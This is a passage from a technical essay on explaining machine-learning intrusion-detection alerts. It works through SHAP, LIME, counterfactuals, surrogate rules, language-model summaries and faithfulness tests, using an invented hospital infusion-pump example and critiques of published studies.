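Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the record also contains packets per minute, which is always 60 times packets per second, and the detector ignores it. If the software fills in each absent feature separately, packets per minute gets zero and the other three features keep 0.45, 0.15 and 0.30. Under the conditional definition, knowing either rate reveals the other, so each gets 0.20. The SYN share then ranks first with 0.33, and the destination gets 0.17.

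Filling in features separately looks like the better way to explain an alert, since it gives no credit to a feature that the detector never uses, but it can produce records that no network could. Removing near-duplicate features before training can avoid some of this problem. In one standard network dataset, Mwiga, Dida and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Convolution Neural Network and Deep Q-Network Optimization-Based Intrusion Detection*, found that the bytes a machine sends closely track its lost packets, and likewise for the bytes that come back. They dropped one feature from each pair.

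### From three features to forty

The number of feature combinations grows from eight with three features to more than a trillion with 40, so SHAP software either estimates the values or uses the model's structure to calculate them.

KernelSHAP estimates them, and it works with any detector. It draws a sample of combinations, gets a score for each, and fits a formula that adds a fixed amount for every feature present. If *k* of the *n* features are present, the combination gets the weight

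(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* features out of *n*. The weight is largest when almost all or almost none are present. With none or all present it is infinite, which forces the formula to match those two scores exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to every combination gives the Shapley values. For the pump, all six partial combinations have a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns 0.45, 0.15 and 0.30. With 40 features the sample covers a tiny fraction of the combinations, so two runs can give different answers.

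TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for decision trees and for models built from many trees, such as XGBoost. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, but not with the number of feature combinations. It doesn't use sampling, so repeating it on the same record with the same background dataset gives the same result. One version of TreeSHAP replaces absent features with values from the background dataset. The other follows both branches wherever a tree splits on an absent feature, and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. Sarpong and Commey warn that the two versions give different attributions when features are correlated, so naming TreeSHAP without the version doesn't fully describe the method.

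A report should also state which output it explains. For boosted trees, the software often attributes the total *z*, before it is converted to a score between 0 and 1. The pump's attributions would then add up to about 5.9 instead of 0.90, which would confuse an analyst who took them for probabilities.

For a global ranking, builders usually compute SHAP values for many records and average their absolute values for each feature. The ranking depends heavily on which records they choose. The invented hospital has ten attack records among 1.44 million a day. If the unfamiliar destination added 0.15 to the score of each of the ten, that would raise its daily average by about 0.000001. A builder who wants to know what drives the alerts should average over alerts, preferably separately for each type of attack.

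Even then, the ranking may change when the model is retrained. When two features are nearly interchangeable, a boosted model tends to rely on whichever one its first tree happened to pick, which leaves little signal for the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can simultaneously reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. In their survey of 77 public datasets, rankings changed in this way for 68%.

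They recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where the features are equivalent. This is good advice for researchers studying which features matter for detecting floods. It helps the analyst less, because the average describes how models trained this way tend to behave, which may differ from how the hospital's one model behaves.

### LIME, step by step

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model around a single record. For the pump it would go like this:

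1. Make many altered copies of the record, for example one with 380 packets a second and another with a SYN share of 60%.
2. Run every copy through the detector and note the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real record.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, with a penalty that removes all but a few features.
5. Read the remaining weights as the reasons for the alert.

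LIME fits the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*), where *L* is the squared difference between the detector *f* and *g*, weighted by closeness *π*, and Ω is the penalty for complexity.

The pump's eight scores show how the result can differ from SHAP's. Suppose LIME uses only the real record and the three copies in which one feature has gone back to normal, all with equal weight. The fit is

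score = −0.25 + 0.60 R + 0.20 D + 0.40 S

with R, D and S equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. It reproduces all four scores exactly. But the three weights add up to 1.20, and the formula starts from a score that can't exist. If the builder allows only two features, LIME drops the destination and fits 0.05 + 0.50 R + 0.30 S, which puts the alert at 0.85 instead of 0.95.

Lundberg and Lee argue for SHAP because it rules out mismatches like that. Still, LIME's 0.60 has a plain meaning here that SHAP's 0.45 lacks, and an analyst can use it. If the packet rate returned to normal and the other features stayed the same, the score would fall by 0.60, from 0.95 to 0.35.

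Two LIME runs on the same alert can give different explanations because the copies are random. If two features have similar weights, a slightly different set of copies can change which one the penalty removes. Distance is also partly arbitrary, because networking has no rule for whether a change of 50 packets a second is larger or smaller than a change of ten percentage points in SYN share. The builder settles that by choosing how to scale the features, and also chooses how fast a copy's weight shrinks with distance. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's choices as heuristic.

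Some of the copies LIME makes may describe impossible traffic. A connection request (SYN) is about 60 bytes, while a full packet is about 1,500. If 90% of the packets are SYNs, the mean packet size can't be much above 200 bytes. A method that changes each feature separately can easily create a record with a 90% SYN share and a mean size of 1,400 bytes. The detector will score that record, but the score means very little because the training data contained nothing like it. LIME then includes the score in its fit with all the others. SHAP has the same weakness when it fills in absent features separately. A builder can reduce the problem by altering the packets and recomputing the whole record, or by treating features that depend on each other as one.

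### Explaining an anomaly detector

The discussion so far assumes a detector whose score rises with the likelihood of an attack. Many anomaly detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress a record into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder learns from harmless traffic, so it reconstructs familiar records well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is *e*(*x*) = Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)², where *x̂ᵢ* is the reconstructed value of feature *i*. The detector alerts when this error passes a threshold, so an attribution has to explain the error.

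The obvious method, ranking features by their squared reconstruction errors, can point to the wrong feature. For example, suppose a toy autoencoder has two inputs, packet rate and byte rate, scaled so that both are 1 in a normal minute. In harmless traffic they rise and fall together, so the network has learned to store their average and use it to rebuild both. In a suspicious minute, the packet rate is 9 and the byte rate is still 1, so the network rebuilds both as 5. Each is off by 4 and contributes 16 to the error, so the method ranks them equally even though the byte rate hasn't changed.

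SHAP can treat the error itself as the output. With the normal minute as the reference, changing the packet rate alone raises the error from 0 to 32, while changing the byte rate alone leaves it at 0, so SHAP attributes all 32 to the packet rate. This better identifies what changed, but it doesn't show that nine times the packets should have carried more bytes, which an analyst might want to know. Showing both results would take little extra work.

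Some systems have two outputs to explain. In *Explainable Intrusion and Anomaly Detection for IoT Sensor Networks*, Ahmed, Muhammad and Choi (2026) use an autoencoder to flag unusual traffic and a second network to classify the attack, and add SHAP and LIME. In such a design, a feature can make a record unusual without being the reason the second network classifies it as a flood, so the console needs to show which output each attribution explains.

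### Gradients and attention weights

Neural networks allow a cheaper kind of attribution. The gradient measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes very slightly. It can miss the point when the score has levelled off. If the detector gives 0.95 to any rate above 200 packets a second, the gradient at 400 is zero, even though the rate did much to cause the alert. Integrated gradients, a related method, avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a reference record *x*′ to the real one:

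*φᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* (*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) d*α*, with *α* running from 0 to 1

The result again depends on the reference. Sarpong and Commey use the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Each feature gets half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0). Gradient methods don't work for decision trees, because the trees' scores change in jumps and are flat in between.

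Some networks also compute attention weights, which set how strongly one part of the input influences the processing of another. These weights are available without a separate explanation method, but researchers disagree about whether they explain a prediction. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that they don't, after finding that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction in language models. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that the conclusion depends on what one expects of an explanation, and that the existence of alternative weights doesn't make the learned ones meaningless.

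The attention weights in Mwiga and colleagues' intrusion detector link flow records to similar flow records. They can show which other traffic influenced a decision, but not whether features such as packet rate or SYN share did. The researchers used SHAP and LIME to examine the influence of those features.

### Theoretical objections and replies

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from an attribution alone about a model's behaviour near a record, such as whether the score would fall if the packet rate dropped a little, or whether the packet rate matters there at all. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the record's score and the background score. It is linear if, in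 a model that adds up a separate term for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. For models as flexible as a moderately sized neural network, no test based on such an attribution can be guaranteed to answer these questions better than random guessing.

The reason is that a complete method has to account for everything between the background and the record. Two invented detectors make this concrete. Both give the pump the eight scores in the table. In one, the effect of packet rate sets in at 100 packets a second, and in the other at 399. SHAP gives the rate 0.45 in both cases. If the pump slowed to 390 packets a second, the score would stay at 0.95 in the first detector and drop to 0.35 in the second. (The theorem itself assumes models that can form continuous slopes, so it doesn't strictly cover trees, but detectors that work in steps have the same problem.)

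This result limits the conclusions a reader may draw, but it is often misstated. Caraker and colleagues, for example, cite it as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both.

To check whether the theorem about guarantees matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets. They tested whether attributions could reveal if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, which most resembles flow records.

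The theorem does not apply to simple cases such as linear models. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. An analyst who wants to know what happens at 390 packets a second can run the detector at that rate. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead drops completeness as too restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds attributions from very simple functions whose explanation is uncontroversial.

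Other critics say Shapley values can mislead about which features matter. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that guarantees the output. They look for irrelevant features with large Shapley values. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give a small example using a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1.

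In the record where both features are 1, the first feature guarantees the output by itself, yet its SHAP value is zero. The average output over all inputs is 0.75, and knowing the first feature raises it to 1. If the second feature is already known, the average is 1.25, and knowing the first lowers it to 1. These two changes cancel, which gives the first feature its value of zero. The second feature has a SHAP value of 0.25, even though it makes no difference once the first is fixed.

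Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. Their totals imply that this happened for about 10% of all inputs, and that an irrelevant feature came top for fewer than 0.2%. They weighted all inputs equally, although some inputs are more common than others in real traffic. Ranking features in the wrong order for one alert in ten would still be hard to accept on a hospital console.

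Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but blame the choice of *v*. They propose another, in which a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. For the pump, we assume that each feature is either normal or as observed, and that the output is an alert above 0.5. The packet rate and either of the other two features together guarantee an alert. No feature does so alone, and the destination and SYN share together reach only 0.35. The new attributions are 0.67 for the packet rate and 0.17 for each of the others. The SYN share no longer ranks above the destination, because either one is enough to push a minute with a high packet rate over the threshold.

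SHAP's usual *v* suits an analyst who asks why the score is so far above normal, and the critics' version suits one who asks what was sufficient to trigger the alert. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features from both versions on eleven datasets and reported "essentially no correlation", but their own figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0.0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small table of flower measurements.

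Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an attribution is a statistic that summarises a complicated function, much as a mean summarises a set of data, and that it is useful only if people know how to interpret it. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined them perfectly. This is a fair defence of using SHAP to find faults in a detector, where a misleading chart wastes an afternoon of the builder's time, but it is weaker when the chart helps to decide whether a nurse has to find another pump.

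### What an attribution leaves out

The pump's record fits malware, a retry bug and a forged address equally well, so all three would get the same attributions. No improvement to SHAP can show which one was the cause, or even whether it was malicious.

Adding clinical data doesn't remove this limit. Siqueira and colleagues found in a case study that patients' physiological signals were crucial for detecting spoofing, in which an attacker sends false data. An attribution could then rank heart rate first, but it would look the same whether someone had forged the reading or the patient's heart was really racing.

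The attribution also doesn't identify the type of attack unless the detector has a separate output for each type. If the detector gives only an overall attack score, "SYN share: 0.30" doesn't mean that the model classified the traffic as a flood.

The attributions also don't show which response would lower the score. Blocking the unfamiliar address would not necessarily reduce it by the destination's 0.15, because that figure comes from changing one field in a record, while a firewall rule changes how the pump behaves. If the pump keeps retrying, every attempt to reach the blocked address will fail after the connection request, so the SYN share may climb above 90% and the score may go up.

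## Explaining by counterfactual, rule or written summary

SHAP and LIME list how much each feature contributed to a score and leave the reader to interpret the list. Three other kinds of explanation need less interpretation. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the record that would have cancelled the alert. A rule gives the conditions under which the detector alerts. A written summary describes the alert in ordinary prose. Builders now often use a language model to write it.

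### The smallest change that cancels an alert

To find a counterfactual for a record *x*, software looks for another record *x*′ that solves this problem:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) < 0.5 and *x*′ ∈ *P*

Here *d* is the distance between the two records, 0.5 is the alert threshold, and *P* is the set of records that real traffic could produce. Many methods replace the strict limit on the score with a penalty. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, minimise the sum of two terms, one that grows with the detector's attack score and another that grows with distance from the original record.

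The eight scores used earlier to calculate SHAP values are enough to find the pump's counterfactuals. If only the destination returns to normal, the score is 0.75, and if only the SYN share does, it is 0.55. Both scores would still raise an alert. Returning only the packet rate to normal lowers the score to 0.35, so the explanation is "At its usual 5 packets a second, this pump would not have raised an alert." Anyone with access to the detector can check this explanation with a single run.

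Counterfactual explanations suit the contrastive questions that Miller found people ask. The analyst wants to know why there was an alert rather than no alert, and a counterfactual describes a record that would not have raised one. Counterfactuals are also close to the kind of explanation that the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case.

An alert can have several valid counterfactuals. If the pump had still sent 400 packets a second, but to its usual server and with a normal SYN share, the score would also have been 0.35. This counterfactual changes two features instead of one, but it describes a drug-library download, which a clinical engineer would recognise. An analyst who sees only the one-feature counterfactual might wrongly conclude that any burst of traffic from a pump triggers an alert.

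The smallest change can also be too small to be useful. SHAP gave identical attributions for the two detectors compared in the previous section, but their counterfactuals are 99 and 398 packets a second. A builder would learn from the 398 figure that the detector has a strange threshold, but an analyst would learn nothing from it about how the pump normally behaves.

### Keeping the answer possible

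*P* is the hardest part of the problem to specify. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses two kinds of limit, one on the range of a feature and one on whether and in which direction it may change. A person's age, for example, can only go up. For the pump, the SYN share has to stay between 0% and 100%, and the device type can't change. But these limits apply to one feature at a time, so they wouldn't keep packets per minute equal to 60 times packets per second.

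Galwaduge and Samarabandu tested several methods on 1,000 attack records from each of three public datasets. The table compares DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a widely used method that looks for several different counterfactuals at once, with the faster version of their own method, which generates records with a diffusion model. "Valid" is the share of attacks for which the method found at least one record that the detector classified as harmless.

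| Dataset | Features | DiCE: valid | DiCE: features changed | Diffusion: valid | Diffusion: features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 34 | 99% | 33.2 | 100% | 17.9 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | 32 | 4% | 3.8 | 99% | 16.3 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 49 | 100% | 3.6 | 100% | 30.7 |

DiCE produced short, valid counterfactuals on only one dataset, where they took about 36 seconds to generate. The diffusion method nearly always finds a counterfactual, but it changes more than half the features, and no analyst can learn much from 18 simultaneous changes.

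Their measure of plausibility checks whether a record lies close to real ones, which doesn't guarantee that the traffic is possible. The five counterfactuals they print for one alert each describe a flow of a single packet with an average gap of 0.5 between packets, which is impossible because a gap requires at least two packets.

### A test on medical traffic

Kaur and Gupta (2025), in *Explainable AI Assisted IoMT Security in Future 6G Networks*, used DiCE, SHAP and LIME to explain individual decisions by a random forest. Their data came from a medical 5G test bed and has about 145,000 records of network traffic and machine activity, such as processor time. Because attacks were scarce, they added synthetic ones with SMOTE, which interpolates between real records, and then worked with 4,000 harmless and 4,000 attack records. The random forest classified 99.85% of the test records correctly.

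For one attack, DiCE returned three records that the model classified as normal.

| Feature | Attack record | Counterfactual 1 | Counterfactual 2 | Counterfactual 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source bytes | 2,306.7 | 1,674 | 1,664 | 1,675 |
| Destination bytes | 307.6 | 272 | 272 | 272 |
| Source jitter (variation in packet timing) | 230.0 | 253.2 | 253.2 | 253.2 |
| Destination jitter | 298.9 | 337.6 | 337.6 | 337.7 |

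Kaur and Gupta conclude that less traffic and lower jitter make the record normal. The byte counts fall, but jitter rises by 10% to 13% in all three counterfactuals. Their reading matches what a security expert would expect of an attack, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed. The three counterfactuals are nearly identical, although the method is named for producing diverse ones. The attack record also includes seven-tenths of a byte, which no machine can send, so it is probably one of the synthetic records.

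They present the three methods as confirming one another. But for the attack, SHAP ranked processor and memory features highest, while DiCE changed traffic features. The two methods answer different questions, so both lists could be right, but they don't confirm each other.

### Who can act on a counterfactual

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, recommends counterfactuals for security teams because they suggest what to investigate. For the pump, the analyst would first find out why the packet rate rose.

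However, a counterfactual is a poor guide to how to respond to an alert. Someone refused a loan can act on one by paying off a debt, but in intrusion detection the intruder is best placed to act on it, by slowing the flood until the alert stops. The hospital could also stop the alert by limiting the pump to 5 packets a second at the switch, but this would leave any malware in place.

### Extracting rules from a black box

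A single rule reproduces the detector's decision for all eight combinations of the pump's features: alert if the packet rate is high and either the destination is unfamiliar or the SYN share is high. Both counterfactuals follow from this rule, because each makes the alert condition false in a different way.

With 40 features, nobody can list every combination, so builders approximate the detector with a surrogate model, usually a small decision tree:

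1. Run the detector on many records and note its decisions.
2. Train the tree to predict those decisions, whether or not they were correct.
3. Read each path from the first question to a leaf as an if-then rule.
4. Run the tree and the detector on new records and count how often they agree.

The result of the last step is called fidelity. If *s*(*x*) is the tree's decision and *y*(*x*) the detector's, then over *N* records

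fidelity = (number of records with *s*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)) / *N*

At the invented hospital, rules with 95% fidelity would disagree with the detector on 72,000 of the day's 1.44 million records. The detector raises only about 1,450 alerts a day, so the rules could disagree with it on every alert. Even a "tree" consisting of the single rule "never alert", which explains no alerts, would agree with the detector on 99.9% of records.

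In *ExAI5G*, Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2026) trained a neural network to sort 5G traffic into harmless records and eight types of attack. They then extracted a surrogate tree with 16 rules, which agreed with the network on 99.72% of 194,829 test records and disagreed on about 550. The six rarest attack types, including device spoofing and unauthorised data access, have only 583 test records between them. The rules could therefore miss almost all of those attacks and still reach 99.72% agreement.

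Sheikhi and colleagues don't report fidelity by attack type, but another of their results suggests a problem there. A tree of the same depth, trained on the true labels, had a macro F1 score of 0.487, compared with 0.854 for the network. A random forest scored 0.989, so the network wasn't the most accurate black box available. The paper calls the whole system "completely transparent", which is too strong because the rules come from a model other than the network.

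Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI/ML for Network Security* that it is hard to make a tree match a model closely and still keep it small enough to read. Their tool, Trustee, searches for trees that meet both goals, and they used it mainly to find models that had learned the wrong things from their datasets.

A builder can at least measure fidelity separately for alerts and for each type of attack. The console can also run the surrogate on every alert and withhold the rule when the surrogate's decision differs from the detector's. These checks don't fully solve the problem because, as Rudin objects, two models can reach the same decision for different reasons.

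### From explanations to firewall rules

*XNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that turns explanations into firewall rules meant to stop the attack. Many neural detectors judge a packet partly by the packets before it, so the system first searches for a short stretch of earlier traffic that gives nearly the same score. It then alters that traffic, giving more weight to recent packets, and fits a linear model much as LIME does. Unlike LIME, it groups related features, such as all the TCP fields, and can drop a whole group at once.

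The system uses the remaining features to choose whether to block one flow, one machine or a set of machines. The operator can protect critical services with a whitelist and choose among three blocking strategies. Before Wei and colleagues corrected the detectors' errors, the passive strategy, which blocks only malicious flows, stopped 74.3% of malicious traffic and 0.3% of harmless traffic. The intermediate strategy stopped 95.7% of malicious traffic and 1.5% of harmless traffic. The aggressive strategy, which cuts off whole machines, stopped 97.3% of malicious traffic but considerably more harmless traffic.

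For the pump, the passive strategy would block the flow to the unfamiliar address, and the aggressive one would disconnect the pump. The aggressive strategy stops less than two percentage points more of the malicious traffic than the intermediate one, which is a weak reason to disconnect a device that may be treating someone. These figures measure how well the blocking works, and a rule can block an attack well even if it misstates why the detector raised the alert.

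*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents a successor to XNIDS that allows groups of features to overlap. The new method does better than XNIDS on measures that account for the groups and about as well on conventional ones. It also translates the features into terms that security analysts use.

### Turning an alert into prose

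This kind of translation is useful because few people think in feature weights. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) gives the example of telling an administrator that a camera sent an unusual number of SYN packets to many destinations, instead of reporting a high weight. A fixed template can produce such sentences, but a language model can cover more situations and combine more sources.

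Language models were first used in this work to detect intrusions. *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (Houssel and Layeghy, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 were bad at recognising malicious flows but promising for explaining them. The follow-up, *eX-NIDS* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025), left detection to another system and gave the language models 50 malicious flows to explain. One prompt contained only the flow record, and the other added feature definitions, protocol names, threat intelligence about the addresses, and earlier connections between the same machines. Two experts checked the explanations and counted one as correct only if every argument in it was correct.

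| Model and prompt | Correct | Uses feature values properly | Free of invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, record only | 26% | 84% | 42% |
| Llama 3, with context | 36% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4, record only | 40% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-4, with context | 80% | 100% | 92% |

The added context helped a lot with facts, and with GPT-4 it also doubled the share of correct explanations. But the explanation Houssel and colleagues print to show the improvement has obvious faults. It describes SYN, ACK and FIN flags in one flow as unusual, although an ordinary TCP connection uses all three to open, continue and close. It also suggests that 2,406 bytes of outgoing data, about a page of text, could be data theft.

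Both language models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. The larger problem is that neither prompt included anything about how the detector reached its decision, and a better model would not fix that. Two detectors can give the same record the same score for different reasons, so no language model can work out the reason from the record. Its output is a justification, in the sense of the ISO/IEC draft.

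Adding context can even make the text a less accurate account of how the detector reached its decision. The first reason in the printed example is that the sender's address is known for password-guessing attacks. That information came from the threat intelligence, and there is no evidence that the detector had access to it. An analyst would want to know it, but might wrongly infer that the detector checks addresses against such lists and will catch the next listed address.

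### Giving the language model the attributions

One remedy is to put the attributions in the prompt. Sheikhi and colleagues gave four language models the predicted class, the matching rule from the surrogate tree, and the five most influential features with their values and attributions. Software then checked whether words such as "high" and "low" matched the sign of each attribution, and the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 out of 1. Two security experts rated 20 of the explanations lower for faithfulness, with average scores of 3.3 to 4.1 out of 5.

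The automatic check has a flaw that comes from the prompt. Sheikhi and colleagues told the models to call a value "high" if its attribution was positive and "low" if it was negative. But the sign only shows whether the feature raised or lowered the score, and a large value can lower it. For one harmless record, three of the models described a connection time of 519 seconds as low and the fourth as high. The check gives credit for "low" even if 519 seconds is unusually long.

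The experts' ratings don't show whether the explanation was faithful either, because the experts saw the predicted class and the explanation but not the attributions. They could judge only whether the explanation was plausible.

One of the explanations also shows how prose can hide a fault in the detector. A model described the value 598,269 for the feature "tcp.stream" as a sign of many connections, but that feature is only an identification number for the connection. A builder who saw it near the top of a plain list of attributions might have asked why the detector relied on an arbitrary number, but the written explanation made that reliance seem reasonable.

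*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes a system for finding bank accounts used to launder money, suggests better safeguards. The system gives a language model the ten largest of 280 SHAP values, with each feature's actual value and direction of influence. The text must name the features behind each warning sign, and experts regularly rate the results. An intrusion detector's console could also automatically reject any text that names a feature outside the list or gives a number that differs from the record.

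The builder can also test whether the language model uses the attributions. If the prompt for the pump keeps the same record but swaps the attributions of packet rate and destination, the main reason given in the summary should change too. If the main reason is still a flood of connection requests, the model is basing the summary on the record and a familiar attack pattern, not on the attributions.

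*NLLog* (2026) avoids part of the problem by rewriting log entries as sentences before detection instead of after it. The analyst therefore reads the same sentences the detector used, ranked by TreeSHAP according to their influence on the score. On logs from a supercomputer, removing the top-ranked sentences from correctly detected anomalies lowered the estimated probability of an anomaly by 0.55 on average. The rewriting step can still introduce errors, but they affect both the detector and the analyst.

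Even a summary that follows the attributions exactly can claim too much. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that SHAP values can't prove malicious intent, so a summary of the pump's alert should not mention an attacker.

### Choosing a form by the question

| Form | Question it answers | Answer for the pump | Main risk |
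|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have prevented this alert? | A packet rate of 5 a second | Impossible traffic, or one answer presented as the only one |
| Rule | When does the detector alert? | When the rate is high and either the destination is unfamiliar or the SYN share is high | Rules that differ from the detector on rare attacks |
| Written summary | What does this alert mean to someone who doesn't work with features? | The pump is sending far more traffic than usual, mostly connection requests | Reasons that the detector did not use |

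An auditor will mostly need the rules, while an analyst investigating one alert will get more from the counterfactual. A written summary can explain either to a clinical engineer, provided it separates what made the detector alert from other evidence. For the pump, one part could read, "The detector reacted mainly to the packet rate, and at the usual rate it would not have alerted." A second part, labelled as background, could add the address's reputation and any maintenance recorded that morning. The builder can check the first part against the detector, but the analyst has to check the second against its sources.

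## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model, stable and affordable

The builder of a black-box detector can test its explanations before any analyst sees them, using only the detector and some recorded traffic. One test is not enough, because a method that gave packet rate as the reason for every alert would be fast and perfectly stable but often wrong. Later studies have reused the six criteria that Warnecke and colleagues set out in 2019. *E-XAI* (Arreche, Guntur and Roberts, 2024) applied them to SHAP and LIME on three network-intrusion datasets, and Arreche's 2024 poster on the project concluded that explanation methods still needed improvement on all six before production use.

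### Removing the features that are supposed to matter

The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. In the pump example, removing a feature means returning it to its value in a normal minute. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.35 for the packet rate, 0.55 for the SYN share, and 0.75 for the destination. SHAP ranked the three features in that order, so it passes this first check.

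The tester then removes the features one after another, in the order the explanation gives, and computes the area under the curve of scores:

area = (1/*n*) × Σ (*s*ₖ₋₁ + *s*ₖ) / 2, with *k* running from 1 to *n*

Here *s*ₖ is the score after *k* removals and *n* is the number of features. If the explanation ranks the most influential features first, the score should fall sharply after the first few removals, which makes the area small.

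| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's order: rate, SYN share, destination | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Reverse of SHAP's order | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

An explanation fails if its area is no smaller than the average area for random orders. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether an area of 0.43 was good or bad.

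A second version of the test also uses the sizes of the attributions. The tester removes each feature separately and correlates the falls in score with the attributions. For the pump, the falls are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, which are proportional to SHAP's 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, so the correlation is 1. For the hypothetical console display that gave 0.45 to the SYN share and 0.30 to the packet rate, the correlation is only 0.5.

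Checking the total could not have separated these two sets of attributions, but it is still worth doing because it catches software errors. Tolay checked 50 records for XGBoost and found a largest error of about 0.000004 on the model's internal scale. This result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the reasons make sense.

Warnecke and colleagues ran the removal test on four neural networks that detect malware or vulnerable code. The average area was 0.43 for integrated gradients, 0.58 for LIME and 0.82 for SHAP. Two later studies of network intrusion detection ranked the methods differently. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) used 2,000 alerts and found DeepLIFT the most faithful, followed by LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. (DeepLIFT compares a neural network's internal activity for a record with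 its activity for a reference record.) In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues tested neural networks on four datasets. SHAP came first with an average correlation of 0.63, and LIME last with 0.28.

The three studies used different models, data and versions of the test, so their results don't contradict one another. A builder therefore can't choose a method from a published ranking and has to run the test on the detector the hospital will use.

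### When removal creates impossible traffic

Critics object that removing a feature, like altering one for SHAP or LIME, can produce a record that no real network could generate. The score may then fall because the detector was not trained on similar records, rather than because the feature was important. For example, if the pump's record also contains packets per minute, returning only packets per second to normal produces a record of a pump that sends 5 packets a second and 24,000 a minute.

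El-Mahmoud and colleagues list four kinds of rule that altered records often break:

- Each value has to be possible, so a packet count can't be negative.
- Related values have to be in the right order, with the mean packet length between the minimum and the maximum.
- Features that belong to one protocol have to be zero for others, so traffic that doesn't use TCP can't have TCP flags.
- A feature that software calculates from others has to match them.

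They prove that if two detectors respond identically to every record that obeys the rules, a method that queries only such records will explain both in the same way. A method that also queries records that could not occur in real traffic can give the two detectors different explanations.

They then adapted four explanation methods to account for the rules. For LIME, this changed the sign of the faithfulness correlation in five of 12 comparisons, and the average for neural networks fell from 0.28 to −0.07. It is hard to say whether LIME really got worse, because the faithfulness test still replaced features with their averages, which can break the same rules.

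The simplest way to reduce the problem is to take replacement values from a real harmless record of the same device. A more thorough method, as with LIME, is to edit the captured packets and recompute the whole record. Recomputing also helps when two features carry the same information, because removing only one may leave the score unchanged and make a correct explanation look wrong. Comparing the result with that of removing features in random order also helps somewhat, since random removal creates strange records too.

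Another way to avoid giving the detector records with strange replacement values is to retrain it without the feature. But this measures whether the remaining data can replace the feature, not whether the original detector used it. In Tolay's study, XGBoost's own importance ranking was heavily concentrated on a feature called "Number", yet retraining without it lowered the F1 score by only 0.00002. An explanation that put "Number" first could still have been faithful to the original model, which may have relied on the feature even though other data could replace it.

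### Explanations that are too long or empty

A faithful explanation may still list too many features to be useful. To measure sparsity, Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, scaled each record's attributions to run from 0 to 1 and calculated, for each threshold *τ*,

CTS(*τ*) = (number of features with a scaled attribution of *τ* or less) / *n*

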